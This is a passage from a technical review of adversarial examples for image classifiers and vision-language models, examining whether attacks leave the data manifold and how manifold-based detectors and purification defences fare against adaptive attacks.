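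The two budgets have different units, since one limits changes to pixels and the other limits changes to the numbers behind the curve. Trying many sizes for the on-manifold attack makes the comparison fairer, but the attack may have been too weak, because its success fell when the budget went above 0.075. A larger budget permits every change that a smaller one does, so the strongest possible attack can't succeed less often with a larger budget.

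Kindermans and Staats explain that large changes often altered the true label or made the curve easier to classify. PGD moves the network's answer away from the original label, so it can turn a curve into a member of the other class, which makes the network's new answer correct. A search that avoided such changes might reduce accuracy below 94.8%.

In another test, they enlarged the manifold instead of restricting the attack, by training a new network on images with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a typical length of 4.8, so a perturbation of length 0.15 no longer took an image outside the training distribution. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were again mostly on difficult curves.

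This fits the off-manifold explanation, but the relation between errors in noise and adversarial examples also predicts it, whether or not the data lie on a manifold. Kindermans and Staats also split each attack on this network into a part along the original manifold and a part off it. The perturbations now concentrated on meaningful places in the drawing, but most of their effect still came from the off-manifold part.

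Squiggles is also relevant to the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Attacks on the network trained without noise spread a faint checkerboard pattern over much of the image. The program draws every pixel more than about ten pixel widths from the curve as exactly black, so a pattern there can't help predict the label. Any effect of that part of the perturbation must come from an arbitrary response of the network, not from a useful non-robust feature.

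Kindermans and Staats doubt that noise training would work as well for photographs. When they doubled the width of the drawings to 120 pixels, the most effective on-manifold attack left accuracy at 98.62%. But a pixel attack with twice the length, and so the same average change per pixel, reduced even the noise-trained network's accuracy to 88.52%. Similar training had helped far less on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which also have fewer images and less reliable labels.

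### Errors in the stand-ins

Distances measured to the approximate manifolds can be too large or too small. On EMNIST, the 50 neighbours may be much further from the original image than the adversarial example is. If the manifold curves between them, a flat patch can miss its true directions, making the measured distance too large. The patch can also have too many dimensions. Pope and colleagues estimated that MNIST has far fewer than 50, so many of the patch's 50 directions may lead off the manifold, which would make the measured distance too small.

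If a learned decoder can produce letters or clothes that would never occur in reality, an attack on its latent code may find errors that are off the manifold. If the decoder leaves out real variation, the attack misses on-manifold errors. Both problems probably affected the results on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, but neither affects those on FONTS, where the decoder is exact. Even on FONTS, the measured distance can be too large if the search for the closest image stops early.

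FONTS and Squiggles avoid most of these problems, but they are much cleaner than photographs. A camera adds noise to every picture, which gives the manifold of photographs some thickness. Random noise of one brightness step per value moves a 400 × 400 colour image by about 2.7 in the ℓ2 norm. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that changes of about 0.16 were enough to fool one undefended network at that resolution on most images. An adversarial photograph can therefore be closer to a noise-free original than an ordinary photograph is. Whether it counts as off the manifold then depends on the pattern of the change, which distance alone doesn't capture.

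### Why a random step is also nearly perpendicular

Even with an exact manifold, a nearly perpendicular perturbation is weak evidence about how attacks work. Take a random step of length 1 in a space with D dimensions. The squares of its D components add up to 1, and by symmetry each is 1/D on average. If the manifold has d dimensions, the part of the step along it has an average squared length of d/D. The typical length of the perpendicular part is therefore about

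√(1 − d/D)

The same average holds if every pixel moves up or down by a fixed amount at random, which is the kind of change that an ℓ∞ budget allows. For the tests with a known or approximate surface, this gives:

| Dataset | Dimensions of the surface (d) | Pixels (D) | Perpendicular part of a random step | Typical angle from perpendicular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FONTS | 6 | 784 | 99.6% of its length | 5° |
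| EMNIST, 50 neighbours | 50 | 784 | 96.8% | 15° |
| Squiggles | at most 200 | 3,600 | at least 97.2% | at most 14° |

(The figure for Squiggles follows from the 100 points that determine each drawing, because each point has two coordinates.)

A random perturbation would therefore also have ended up at a distance from the manifold about equal to its length. The finding of Stutz and colleagues shows that attacks don't move mainly along the manifold, but it can't show that they move off it more than random perturbations do. That would take a comparison with random directions, and in the projections of Shamir and colleagues the difference was small.

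The comparison of damage in Squiggles is more informative because it doesn't depend on the angle of the perturbation. The network handled changes along the manifold well and small pixel changes very badly. But most off-manifold directions also do little damage. Song and colleagues found that random noise of up to 8 brightness steps reduced accuracy from 92% to 87%, while repeated gradient steps within the same limit reduced it to 0%. Both leave the manifold, so the damage depends on which off-manifold direction the attacker chooses.

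## Attacks restricted to the data manifold

An ordinary attack on a photograph can move it off the manifold. To find out how much vulnerability remains when attacks can't do this, researchers have restricted them to an approximation of the manifold. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* that attacks near the manifold succeed more often than attacks that leave it. This seems to contradict much of the earlier evidence, but the comparisons use different limits on the size of the change and different definitions of the manifold.

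### Two ways to confine an attack

One of Xiao and colleagues' attacks changes the code from which a generative model makes an image, as Stutz and colleagues had done. Their generative models were variational autoencoders, in which an encoder turns each image into a code and a generator turns a code and a class label back into an image. The budget limits the change to the code but not the change to the pixels. Xiao and colleagues chose the budget by looking at the quality of the generated images, and set it to 1 for MNIST, where a code has 10 numbers, and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, where it has 128.

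The other attack is restricted to the k directions in which the training images of a class vary most. It searches for the most damaging change within these directions, up to a fixed ℓ2 length. For comparison, the same attack was run within the k directions in which the images vary least, which were treated as off-manifold. This method needs no generator, and an ordinary attack with the same budget could make all the same changes.

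### How often the attacks succeeded

The table gives the accuracy under PGD on the pixels and under PGD on the code. The pixel budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two datasets.

| Dataset and training | Clean images | Attack on pixels | Attack on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
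| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 67.26% | 7.31% | 0.34% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 50.85% | 27.27% | 4.18% |

Adversarial training on pixel changes clearly gives little protection against changes to the code. The evidence is weaker for ordinarily trained networks. On MNIST the pixel attack did more damage. On CIFAR-10 the attack on the code did more damage by two points, but a stronger pixel attack would probably reverse that, since AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the ordinarily trained network on RobustBench to 0.0% with the same budget.

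Some of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 may come from the generator itself. Xiao and colleagues report that even small changes to the code gave blurred images, which is why they kept the budget so low. A single gradient step on the code reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 7.07%. Their tables don't include the network's accuracy on unattacked reconstructions, which would show how much of the loss is due to blur.

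The attack along principal directions avoids this problem. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, it left 12% accuracy within the 500 widest directions and 22% within the 500 narrowest. Unrestricted PGD left 5.27%. On an adversarially trained network, with 1,000 directions each, the figures were 58.74% for the widest and 66.43% for the narrowest. (The paper's wording is contradictory about which figure belongs to which attack, but its conclusion requires this order.)

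The figures for the adversarially trained network are hard to interpret, because Xiao and colleagues also report that it kept 73.22% accuracy under unrestricted PGD. With the same budget and an equally good search, an unrestricted attack would do at least as much damage as a restricted one, so the two attacks must have differed in budget or in search quality.

### Why this is compatible with off-manifold attacks

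The studies put different limits on the attacker:

| CIFAR-10 or Squiggles test | Stand-in for the manifold | Limit on the change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues | 128 directions from an autoencoder | ℓ2 length in pixels | Confined attacks need 6.2 times the length of unrestricted ones |
| Xiao and colleagues, code | Everything the generator can produce | Size of the change to the code | 3.41% accuracy, against 5.39% under the pixel attack |
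| Xiao and colleagues, principal directions | The 500 widest directions | ℓ2 length in pixels | 12% accuracy, against 22% for the 500 narrowest |
| Kindermans and Staats | Exact, from a drawing program | Size of the change to the code | 94.8% accuracy, against 12.86% under the pixel attack |

The test with principal directions gives both attacks the same number of directions, but in an ordinary attack far more directions lead off the manifold than along it. If a classifier is roughly linear near an image and equally steep in all 3,072 directions, an attack confined to any 500 of them is as strong as an unrestricted attack with √(500/3,072), or about 40%, of the budget. Individual wide directions can therefore be more damaging than narrow ones even though an unrestricted attack gets most of its effect from the many directions off the manifold.

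The 500 widest directions are also a very loose approximation of the manifold. Pope and colleagues estimated that CIFAR-10 has only 13 to 26 dimensions. Even if the 500 directions include all those along the manifold at a given image, a random step within them would have a component perpendicular to the manifold about 97% as long as the step itself. In photographs, the widest directions are mostly smooth changes of brightness and colour, and the narrowest are fine patterns. The experiment is therefore better evidence about smooth and fine changes than about changes on and off the manifold.

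In the attack on the code, the lack of a pixel limit matters most. The unrestricted perturbations that Shamir and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 were about 0.3 long, so one confined to the manifold would have to be about 1.9 long. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits a length of at most 1.74, but a generator can move an image much further than that. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their generated images are not close to the originals. Their results show that networks make many errors on images a generator can produce when large changes are allowed, but not that a change of a given size does more damage on the manifold than off it.

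### When the true label changes

A large move along the manifold can change what an image shows. If an attack on a handwritten 3 gradually closes its two gaps, the result is an 8, and a classifier that labels it "8" is correct. Automatic scoring would still count this as a successful attack, because the new label doesn't match the original one. Limits on pixel changes are usually small enough to prevent this. A limit on changes to the latent code does not guarantee it, because the same change to a code can alter one image slightly and another completely.

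The usual safeguard is to condition the generator on the class, as Xiao and colleagues did. This works only if the generator produces recognisable images of that class, and it can also make the task too easy. After training on attacked codes, their MNIST network correctly classified 99.66% of images under a single-step attack on the code, but only 98.63% of clean images. One likely reason is that the generator, which is given the correct digit, redraws ambiguous digits more clearly. Taking labels from the generator can therefore understate or overstate a classifier's performance.

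The problem is greatest when the attacker makes an image from scratch, because there is no original photograph to compare it with. The attacker can ask a generator for a class, treat that class as the true label, and alter a random code until the classifier gives a different answer. Generated adversarial examples go back at least to *Generating natural adversarial examples* (2017) and *Constructing unrestricted adversarial examples with generative models* (2018). Xiao and colleagues note that such images can look more natural than the results of pixel attacks, but a natural-looking image can still have the wrong label. If the generator is asked for a cat and produces a convincing dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct, so the image is not an adversarial example.

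Xiao and colleagues did not have people check their attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues did check theirs, and judged about 28% of the successful pixel attacks on their CIFAR-10 network invalid, which gives some idea of the possible error. If the same share of the failures under the attack on the code were invalid, removing them would raise the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 8.5% to about 11.4%. About 91% of the failures would have to be invalid for its accuracy to reach the 50.18% it kept under the pixel attack. Label changes alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap, although blurred images could raise the invalid share well above 28%.

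On Squiggles, where a program checks the true labels, the network withstood the on-manifold attack much better, but it was also trained on far more images, and those images were much simpler.

### Why adversarial training misses these attacks

Xiao and colleagues explain the weak protection with the two-class Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues used. The classifier learns the mean and covariance of the data, and its loss is the negative log-probability of an input under its own class. An attacker therefore tries to make the input as improbable as possible under that class.

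Consider a direction with variance λ, and an input at distance v from the mean. Moving it a further distance t from the mean raises the loss by

(2vt + t²) / (2λ)

With t = 0.5, the loss for an input that starts one standard deviation from the mean rises by about 0.6 if the standard deviation is 1, and by 17.5 if it is 0.1. If the data don't vary in some direction, the loss becomes infinite. An attack with a pixel budget therefore raises the loss most by moving the input in the directions in which the data vary least, which are those off the manifold.

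Because the generator in this model scales every direction to give the code a variance of 1 along it, an attack on the code has no low-variance directions to exploit. The change that raises the loss most moves the code directly away from the centre. A typical code with q numbers has length √q, so this change, with length η, raises the loss by about η√q + η²/2. The increase can be large, even though the attacked point stays on the manifold.

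The two attacks also teach the classifier different things. In the model, adversarial training makes the classifier overestimate the variance of the data, because it fits attacked inputs as well as natural ones. For attacks on pixels, the factor by which it overestimates a variance λ is

1/2 + 1/(Kλ) + √( 1/4 + 1/(Kλ) )

where K is larger for a smaller budget. If K is 100, a variance of 1 grows by only 2%, while a variance of 0.0001 grows about 110-fold. The classifier learns to expect movement in narrow directions but hardly adjusts to movement in wide ones. Training on attacked codes raises the variance by the same factor in every direction along the manifold. The attacked images on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. Pixel attacks raised mainly the smallest variances, and attacks on the code raised the largest.

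This explains well why each kind of training leaves a classifier vulnerable to the other attack, but the model has two weaknesses. First, an improbable input isn't necessarily misclassified, since moving an input directly away from the other class also makes it less probable. Second, the model implies that narrow directions should do more damage to an ordinarily trained classifier, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment the wide directions did more damage.

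### Training against both kinds of attack

If each kind of training protects against its own attack, a network could train on both. Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tried this on photographs in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They wanted a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly, so they trained the image generator StyleGAN on pictures from ten broad ImageNet classes. They then replaced each picture with the closest one the generator could produce, judging closeness by both visual similarity and pixel differences. The resulting dataset, OM-ImageNet, has 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images, all of which lie on the generator's manifold.

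Their method, dual manifold adversarial training, minimises the sum of two losses for each image with code w:

max over δ of L( f(g(w) + δ), y ) + max over ζ of L( f(g(w + ζ)), y )

Here g is the generator, δ changes each pixel value by at most 4/255, and ζ changes each number in the code by at most 0.02. Lin and colleagues compared four ways of training the same kind of network and tested them with 50 steps of PGD:

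| Training | Clean images | Attack on pixels | Attack on the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| On attacked pixels | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| On attacked codes | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| On both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Compared with training on the pixel attack alone, training on both attacks lowered robust accuracy against the pixel attack by about one point, but raised accuracy under the attack on the code by 13 points and clean accuracy by almost 5. It also raised accuracy by about 10 points against two kinds of attack not used in training, one limited in the ℓ2 norm and one that adds artificial fog. Lin and colleagues found similar improvements on photographs that the generator had not redrawn.

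The quality of the generator seems to matter a great deal. On OM-ImageNet, training on attacked codes raised clean accuracy from 74.72% to 78.10%. Xiao and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10 with their blurrier generator, and clean accuracy fell from 91.80% to 78.93%. Stutz and colleagues had seen a milder effect, in which the gains shrank as the learned manifold became less accurate. On CIFAR-10, training on both pixel and code attacks still gave nearly as much robustness to pixel changes as ordinary adversarial training (49.77% against 50.18%), and it raised accuracy under code attacks from 8.51% to 28.54%.

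Xiao and colleagues also tried adversarial training within the widest principal directions. Training with 100 directions gave the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in that experiment, 96.17%, but did not improve robustness to unrestricted attacks. On-manifold training can thus help a network classify natural images without protecting it from ordinary adversarial examples.

The attack on the code reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on OM-ImageNet to 0.26%. An inaccurate stand-in for the manifold can't explain this, because the generator's manifold is exact there. A more likely reason is that the network was not very accurate even before the attack. It got a quarter of the natural test images wrong, and when errors take up so much of the manifold, few images are far from one. The Squiggles network, which kept 94.8% accuracy under attack, got only 1.25% of natural test images wrong. This fits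 the view of Stutz and colleagues that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes found by deliberate search. The attack may also have lowered accuracy on OM-ImageNet by changing the true class of some images, since this generator isn't told which class to draw and only the attack's small budget keeps an image in its class.

### Transfer between networks

An attacker who can't inspect the target network can attack a substitute, called the surrogate, and hope that the resulting adversarial examples also fool the target. Two recent accounts disagree about the manifold's role in this transfer.

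Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, describe a classifier for two classes as a product of two functions, with the sign of the product as its answer:

f(x) = [ (d(x, B) − d(x, A)) / (d(x, B) + d(x, A)) ] · [ (r − d(x, M)) / (r + d(x, M)) ]

M is the manifold, d is distance, and A and B are the regions of M that the network has learned to assign to each class. The left factor is positive near A and negative near B. The right factor equals 1 on the manifold, falls to 0 at distance r from it and is negative beyond that. If r is 0.1, the right factor is −1/3 for an input 0.2 from the manifold, so the input's label flips. Chen and Liu assume that the classes are far enough apart that no permitted change alters the true label.

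If the surrogate and the target have the same right factor and the original image is in a region the surrogate has learned, an adversarial example for the surrogate also fools the target. This holds even if the surrogate mislabels the original. If it labels a cat "dog", for example, moving the image off the manifold still changes both models' labels. The theorem can therefore explain why inaccurate surrogates still produce adversarial examples that transfer, as Papernot and co-workers observed.

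Chen and Liu also suggest why many transfer attacks fail. If the manifold folds tightly, an input that leaves one fold soon approaches another, so it may never reach a distance r from the manifold. For example, if the folds are 0.1 apart, a point between two of them is never more than 0.05 from the nearest. This explanation is less convincing for images, where the codimension is large. If a background pixel has the same value in every image, changing it moves an image away from all the folds at once, however close together they are.

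The model also assumes that two networks fail at the same distance from the manifold, which is what it needs to explain. The only experiment uses a flat plane in three dimensions, and the network's score fell as points moved off the plane, which is a weaker result than a changed label. Chen and Liu's extension of the transfer theorem to standard neural networks likewise guarantees only that the target becomes less confident. Nakkiran's adversarial examples hardly ever fooled a new network, so networks trained on the same images need not fail in the same places.

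Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. They argue that the decision boundaries of different networks tend to agree near the manifold and diverge away from it, so an attack that drifts off the manifold exploits quirks of the surrogate. Their method passes the altered image through an "anchoring" operation, meant to remove off-manifold changes, before feeding it to the surrogate. It also learns a good starting point for the attack by testing it on slightly altered copies of the surrogate.

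They attacked 5,000 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate and tested the altered images on 12 other networks. Across 16 combinations of existing attack methods, the average success rate rose from 22.52% to 39.28%. With plain PGD, it rose from 15.24% to 28.59%. Anchoring alone gave 20.21% and the learned starting point alone gave 20.04%, so the two parts contributed about equally.

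The default anchoring operation is very simple. It shrinks the image to 90% of its size and enlarges it again, which smooths away fine detail. Liu and colleagues tried several alternatives with PGD and the learned starting point:

| Anchoring operation | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 20.04% |
| DnCNN, a network trained to remove noise | 21.28% |
| OFA-S, a compact diffusion model | 25.40% |
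| Removing high frequencies | 25.94% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.56% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 28.59% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.74% |
| Tiny-SD, a smaller diffusion model | 33.06% |

The two best results came from diffusion models, which fits the manifold explanation. But reducing the number of brightness levels, which uses no information about natural images, did better than the learned denoiser and the compact diffusion model. An attack that still works despite any such distortion can't rely on details that only the surrogate responds to, and this could explain much of the gain without the manifold explanation.

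Anchoring also happens only during the attack, when the surrogate receives the anchored image. The target receives the original image plus the full perturbation, so the adversarial example need not lie closer to the manifold. Testing the explanation would require measuring the distance to the manifold and checking whether, among perturbations of the same size, those closer to it transfer more often.

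## Detecting and removing off-manifold perturbations

If adversarial examples must lie off the data manifold, two kinds of defence should work. A detector could reject inputs that are off the manifold, or a projection could replace each input with the closest point on it. Both need an approximation of the manifold. When such a defence fails, either the adversarial example is on the manifold or the approximation wrongly includes it.

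### Density and uncertainty

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, because moving along it would change what an image shows. They looked for signs of this in the activations of the network's last hidden layer, φ(x), where they expected the manifold to have a simpler shape. If the network assigns an input x to some class, its density score is

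K(x) = Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of that class, and σ sets how quickly each image's contribution falls with distance. If an attack makes the classifier label a cat image "dog", that image should be far from the real dog images and get a low score.

This score can miss an attacked input that ends up close to the wrong class, so Feinman and colleagues added a second one. They ran the network T = 50 times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and measured how much the outputs ŷₜ varied:

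U(x) = (1/T) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖ (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ ‖²

If every run gives the same output, U is 0. If half the runs assign probability 1 to "cat" and the other half assign probability 1 to "dog", U is 0.5.

Detection studies often report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing gives 50%. Feinman and colleagues combined their uncertainty and density scores and reached an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The two scores detected different attacks. When an attack pushed CIFAR-10 images far past the decision boundary, uncertainty rose for only 4% of them, but density fell for 98.8%.

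The unattacked images in this test included some with random noise about as large as the attacks, which is a sensible control for a detector. But random noise also moves an image almost straight off the manifold, so a detector that accepts noisy images and rejects attacked ones must be responding to something other than distance from the manifold.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a score based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. They estimated this local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from the distances to an input's k nearest neighbours. Their formula is the one Pope and colleagues later applied to whole datasets, except that it divides the sum of logarithms by k instead of k − 1. For example, an input at the end of a row of four neighbours,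 at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, has a score of 1.7. If the input moves 3 units away at a right angle to the row, the distances become 3.2, 3.6, 4.2 and 5, and the score rises to 4.2. The distances are now proportionally closer together, as they would be if the neighbours surrounded the point in a space with more dimensions.

Density does not always show this difference. In one of their illustrations, a natural point and an adversarial point have the same density, the same number of neighbours and the same average distance to them, but the natural point has an LID of about 1.5 and the adversarial point has one of about 4.4.

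A step of only 0.1 away from the row would leave the score at 1.7. Adversarial perturbations are usually tiny compared with the distances between images, so LID is unlikely to detect them in the pixels. Ma and colleagues computed it in every layer of the network, using random batches of 100 natural images to find the neighbours. On CIFAR-10, LID began to separate attacked from natural images only in the fully connected layers near the end, and separated them clearly only at the output.

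A classifier that combined the scores from all layers had an AUC of 99.2% on MNIST, 98.9% on CIFAR-10 and 97.6% on SVHN against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Its AUC was lower against the single-step fast gradient attack on CIFAR-10, at 82.4%. Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack designed to lower the LID while fooling the network, but it failed to find a valid adversarial example in at least 95.7% of cases on every dataset.

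These results are stronger evidence about the network than about the image manifold, because an attack succeeds by changing the activations in the last layers, where the score works.

### When the attacker knows about the detector

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors and evaded all of them by including the detector in the attack's objective. Kernel density failed on CIFAR-10 even without this step, as the attacked image had a higher density score than the original in 80% of cases. Feinman and colleagues had seen the density fall for 92% of CIFAR-10 images under another attack by Carlini and Wagner, but that attack changes a few pixels a lot and produced changes that were much larger in ℓ2 norm. The networks also differed, so low density is a property of only some attacks on some networks.

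On MNIST, evading the density score raised the average ℓ2 change from 2.05 to 3.81, large enough for people to start noticing. The uncertainty score was the most effective defence in the study. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of ordinary attacks and 60% of those from a first attempt at an adaptive attack. A better-designed attack evaded it 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this took a change about five times as large as usual, but it was still invisible, at 1.1 in the ℓ2 norm.

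That first attempt shows why a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that a detector works. LID is a more extreme case. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven, including LID, depended on obfuscated gradients. These gradients are missing, random or misleading, so a standard attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist. They worked around this and reduced accuracy with the LID detector to 5% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training, which doesn't obfuscate gradients, kept 47% accuracy with the same ℓ∞ budget.

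Some attacks defeat LID without being designed to. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that LID was ineffective against adversarial examples made for a different network, and that its performance depended on how confidently the attack fooled the classifier. If the LID score measured an image's distance from the data manifold, it shouldn't matter much which network the attack was designed for.

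### Gradients and vision-language embeddings

More recent detectors use similar geometric ideas in other spaces. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) measured the dimension of gradients instead of images. For each input, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of the network's last layer, added it to a reference set of gradients from natural images, and estimated the dimension of the enlarged set. The detector rejected the input if this estimate fell outside the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles for clean inputs.

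They expected attacked inputs to lie in narrow, steep parts of the loss landscape, where their gradients would vary in fewer directions. The gradients' dimension should therefore fall under attack, whereas LID rises. GradID detected at least 92.7% of attacked images on CIFAR-10 for each of five attacks, and between 85.4% and 95.3% on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

Two features of the method make these figures hard to interpret. The percentile thresholds would by design reject about 20% of clean images, and the detection rates don't account for these false positives. The loss is also defined with the true label, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. If an attack lowers the true class's probability from 0.99 to 0.01, the error signal behind the network's last-layer gradient becomes about a hundred times larger. A detector with access to the true label can therefore partly rely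 on whether the classifier was right. Razmjoo and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on non-adaptive attacks.

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (*GeoDetect*, 2026) studied vision-language models such as CLIP, which turn images and texts into comparable vectors called embeddings. The embeddings of natural inputs vary mostly along a few directions. In a test with CLIP, the embeddings of attacked images had more of their length in directions where clean embeddings vary little, and were harder to reconstruct from the ten main directions of the clean data.

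GeoDetect turns this into a detector by scoring each embedding with one of several measures, including density, LID and the average distance to the k nearest clean embeddings (k-NN). A theorem in the paper is meant to explain why such scores work. It says that if attacked embeddings lie far enough from the manifold, they should on average be further from a random clean embedding than another clean embedding is. This doesn't hold for every manifold. For example, the centre of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1 is far from the surface, but it is closer to each point on the surface (distance 1) than two random surface points typically are to each other (about 1.41). The case for GeoDetect therefore depends mainly on its experiments.

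GeoDetect's original evaluation included adaptive attacks, unlike GradID's. The attacker knew the detection score but had to optimise against a different batch of clean images from the one used for detection. The table gives the AUC for image-only attacks before and after they took the score into account. Flickr30k and COCO are collections of captioned photographs, and ALBEF and TCL are two other vision-language models.

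| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, convolutional | 100% to 68% | 100% to 74% | 98% to 84% | 100% to 93% |
| CLIP, transformer | 100% to 61% | 100% to 68% | 99% to 32% | 100% to 84% |
| ALBEF | 100% to 51% | 99% to 72% | 95% to 72% | 92% to 90% |
| TCL | 96% to 51% | 98% to 74% | 91% to 77% | 89% to 89% |

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues conclude that GeoDetect remains robust, which is generous given that the k-NN results are close to guessing in two cases. An AUC of 32% means that the detector usually rated attacked images as less suspicious than clean ones.

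LID held up better on COCO, but the attack may not have been strong enough to test it. When the attack targeted ALBEF's combined image and text representation on Flickr30k, trying to lower the LID score raised the detector's AUC from 74% to 90%. The two tests used different batch sizes, which may explain part of the rise. Still, an attacker wouldn't use an adaptive attack that is easier to detect than the original, so the LID figures are best read as upper limits.

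### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Detection may look easier than classification, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the advantage is limited. Suppose a classifier can also reject inputs, and call it robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. One can then build an ordinary classifier that is robust on the same image up to ε/2:

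1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search within a distance of ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that one.

The search always finds an image the detector accepts, because the original image is accepted and lies within ε/2 of the altered one. Any image the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered image, so it is within ε of the original, where the detector correctly labels everything it accepts.

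The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. If an altered image within ε of the original passes this test, the point halfway between them has the same label as both, so the altered image keeps the original's label.

Tramèr used the first result to check claims for 14 published detectors. In 12 cases, the claims implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, the reported results for LID on MNIST implied at least 99% robust accuracy for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.1, when the best available classifier had 72%. The results for Feinman and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 implied at least 43%, compared with 36% for the best classifier. Most of the 14 evaluations had used only fixed attacks.

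This is a plausibility check and doesn't prove that a detector is broken. For a deep network, the search in step 2 would take too much computation, and a classifier with unlimited computing power might be more robust. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely to explain the claims, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computation. Results for certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, also fit the theorem. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

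The theorem is compatible with the idea that attacks leave the manifold. It implies that a reliable test for being on the manifold, combined with a classifier that makes no errors there, would already solve most of the problem of robust classification. Simple statistics on a network's activations are unlikely to provide such a test.

### Projecting inputs back

Step 2 of Tramèr's construction is a projection: it replaces a rejected input with an acceptable one nearby. MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, combines detection and projection by using autoencoders trained on natural images. It works in two stages:

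1. An autoencoder reconstructs the input. If the reconstruction differs too much from the input, MagNet rejects the input as off-manifold.
2. If the input passes, MagNet gives the classifier a reconstruction instead of the input itself, to remove any smaller perturbation.

An autoencoder's errors limit both detection and removal. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Shamir and colleagues, the distance between images and their reconstructions was greater than the length of a typical adversarial perturbation. An attacker who knows the autoencoder can also treat it and the classifier as a single network. Athalye and colleagues note that computing gradients through both is often enough to defeat a smooth preprocessing step.

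Carlini and Wagner tested a simpler projection, which keeps only the directions in which MNIST digits vary most. With as few as 25 of the 784 directions, a convolutional network trained on the projected digits was still 99% accurate, but it was no more robust than the same kind of network without the projection. However, a flat 25-dimensional space only loosely approximates the manifold, because most points in it aren't digits.

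PixelDefend replaces pixel values with more probable ones. Song and colleagues reported that it achieved 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against repeated gradient steps, but when Athalye and colleagues adapted their attack to it, accuracy with PixelDefend alone was only 9%.

Defense-GAN (Samangouei et al., 2018) uses a generative adversarial network trained on natural images. For every input, it searches from several random codes for the one whose generated image is closest to the input, and the classifier receives that image instead of the input. Gradients are difficult to compute through this long search, which hinders ordinary attacks. But an image that the generator can produce exactly should pass through the projection unchanged, so an attacker can skip the search and look for generated images that the classifier gets wrong. Athalye et al. found that an idealised Defense-GAN with exact projection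 has 0% accuracy on MNIST under attack. The actual defence kept 55% accuracy because its search is imperfect and doesn't always return such images unchanged.

Diffusion purification, which Nie and co-workers proposed in 2022, adds random noise to the input instead of searching for a closest image. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and a classifier labels the result. The added noise should mask the perturbation, and the denoising should produce a natural image.

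How well noise hides a perturbation depends on their relative sizes. Suppose normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is added to every pixel value of either an original image or its altered version, and an observer who knows both images has to guess which one was used. For a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.3, about the average that Shamir and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, the best guess is wrong 23% of the time. For the longest perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, which has ℓ2 length 1.74, the best guess is almost never wrong. The noise leaves this larger perturbation detectable, so removing it depends on what the diffusion model has learned about natural images.

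Purification also uses randomness and a long chain of computations, both of which can obfuscate gradients, so high accuracy under a standard attack is hard to trust.

### On the manifold or only on its stand-in

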